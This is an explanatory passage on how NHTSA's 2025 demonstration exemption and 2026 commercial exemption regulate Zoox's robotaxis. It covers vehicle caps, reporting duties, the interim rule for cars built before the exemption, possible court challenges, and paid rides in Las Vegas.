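NHTSA can also treat bad driving as a safety defect. Sidley reported that Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote in an open letter on July 8 that being unable to detect emergency scenes and respond properly "represents a functional insufficiency". That language suggests NHTSA could pursue a recall even without a standard for such situations. This power covers Waymo as well as Zoox, but the agency usually uses it after something has gone wrong.

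The monthly reports and authorizations may not last long. According to Sidley, NHTSA is revising all eight standards from which it exempted Zoox, seven of them through rules written specifically for vehicles with an ADS. If the new versions allow Zoox's design, the company can certify new cars without an exemption, and those cars would not be subject to the exemption's conditions. Unless NHTSA has performance standards ready by then, changing the rules about mirrors and pedals could end its closest supervision of how the robotaxi drives.

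### The two exemptions side by side

| | Demonstration exemption, August 2025 | Commercial exemption, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | Prohibited | Allowed, where state and local rules also allow them |
| Safety finding | No formal finding of equal safety required | Overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant car |
| Vehicles | Only the cars listed in the letter; at first no more than 50 running at once | Up to 2,500 in each 12-month period |
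| Places | Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County in the original letter; changes needed approval | Set by Operational Authorization, with maps that Zoox must publish |
| Reporting | Most crashes within one business day; other events within five days or monthly | Monthly performance reports, incident data and video, and notice of major releases |
| Duration | One year | Two years, renewable |
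| Ways to stop the cars | NHTSA could modify, suspend or revoke the permission | NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop, or withdraw the exemption |

The vehicle cap is the most visible change. Transport Topics and Axios both gave a total of 5,000 robotaxis over two years, but Congress limited sales to 2,500 in any 12-month period, so Zoox can reach 5,000 only if it spreads their deployment over time. If it deployed 2,000 in June 2027, it could add only 500 more before June 2028, even though the exemption's second year begins on July 31, 2027.

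Zoox is unlikely to reach the 2,500-vehicle cap soon, since it had about 105 cars when it received the exemption. In Las Vegas, a state limit matters more, because the full Nevada permit Zoox was seeking would let it operate up to 100 vehicles.

The two exemptions also expire differently. The demonstration cars had to leave the road when their permission ended, unless another exemption covered them. The commercial exemption's end date probably restricts new cars more than those already in service. NHTSA described its traditional terms as applying for "the lifespan of exempted vehicles", which would make little sense if each car had to leave the road after two years. A robotaxi that Zoox puts into service in June 2028 can probably keep running after the exemption ends that July, as long as it follows the exemption's terms. This gives Zoox a better reason to build expensive cars than a one-year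 permission did.

NHTSA has strong formal power to stop the service under both exemptions. Part 555 also lets any interested person petition NHTSA to end or change a commercial exemption, which gives the unions and safety groups another way to object.

In practice, withdrawing an exemption gets harder as the service grows. Ending a free demonstration with 100 cars would have disappointed some riders, but shutting down a paid service with 2,000 would strand regular customers and could idle a factory. An Operational Authorization lets NHTSA bar Zoox from one type of road or one city without ending the rest of the service. The agency is probably more willing to use this smaller penalty.

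### Cars built before the exemption

Before the existing robotaxis could take fares, NHTSA also had to resolve a problem with Part 555, the regulation for commercial exemptions. The regulation appeared to cover only vehicles that a company built after receiving an exemption, and Zoox had built its entire demonstration fleet before then.

Without a change, the exemption would have applied only to new cars. The existing ones could have kept giving free rides until August 4, when the demonstration permission expired. Zoox would then have had to request an extension or take about 105 working robotaxis off the road. Paid service could not have started until the factory built replacements, which could have been identical to the old cars except for the build date.

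NHTSA dealt with this through an interim final rule that, according to its announcement, gives the administrator discretion to apply an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption's effective date. The agency could make this change by regulation because the obstacle was in its own rules. Section 30113 allows NHTSA to exempt motor vehicles from a standard on grounds that do not depend on when the vehicles were built.

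The rule allowed the 105 demonstration cars to move to the commercial exemption and carry paying passengers. It also allowed Zoox to continue its free rides in San Francisco, where California still prohibited fares, because the cars needed federal permission to carry anyone once the demonstration exemption ended.

There is no obvious safety reason to treat two identical cars differently because one was built a month earlier, but the change may affect how companies behave. Sidley points out that manufacturers can now start production before NHTSA decides on an exemption. This saves time if the agency approves the exemption, but leaves the company with unusable cars if it refuses. A company might also build cars early in the hope of making refusal less likely. NHTSA can discourage this by excluding some of those cars, since the administrator has no duty to include them.

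The interim final rule would be one of the easier parts of the decision to challenge in court. Federal agencies normally have to seek public comment before they change a regulation, and they need a good reason to put an interim rule into force first. If a court struck down only this rule, Zoox could keep the exemption for new cars but might lose coverage for its original fleet.

A challenger could also attack NHTSA's reading of "selling" in the equal-safety basis, since Zoox keeps its cars. NHTSA has a good answer, because if only sellers were eligible, a company that kept its cars would face the whole ban with no way to get an exemption. NHTSA has also been consistent, applying the cap on sales to the cars Zoox deploys.

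### Paid rides begin in Las Vegas

The federal decision let Zoox charge for rides only after it had state and local approval (Funk, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Nevada first. On August 5, it said it would begin paid rides in Las Vegas the following week, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). The planned date was August 10, ten days after the exemption took effect. Zoox needed the full Nevada permit before it could accept a fare. A year earlier, it had only to resolve several compliance items, so much of the state's review had probably happened while the federal ban on fares was still in force.

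The airport service followed on September 3. Fox Business described it as Zoox's first airport operation and reported that travelers could book rides between the airport and the Strip. The route is important for a Las Vegas taxi business because so many visitors fly in and stay in Strip hotels.

Zoox did not start charging for rides in San Francisco, where it needed two state deployment permits to do so. In late November 2026, Hall described only the Las Vegas service as paid.

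The free trips Zoox had begun in Santa Monica by then also needed federal permission. The original demonstration permission had expired in August, so Zoox must have had either a new demonstration permission or an Operational Authorization that covered Santa Monica. Zoox was using the same model of car for paid rides in Nevada and free rides in two parts of California.
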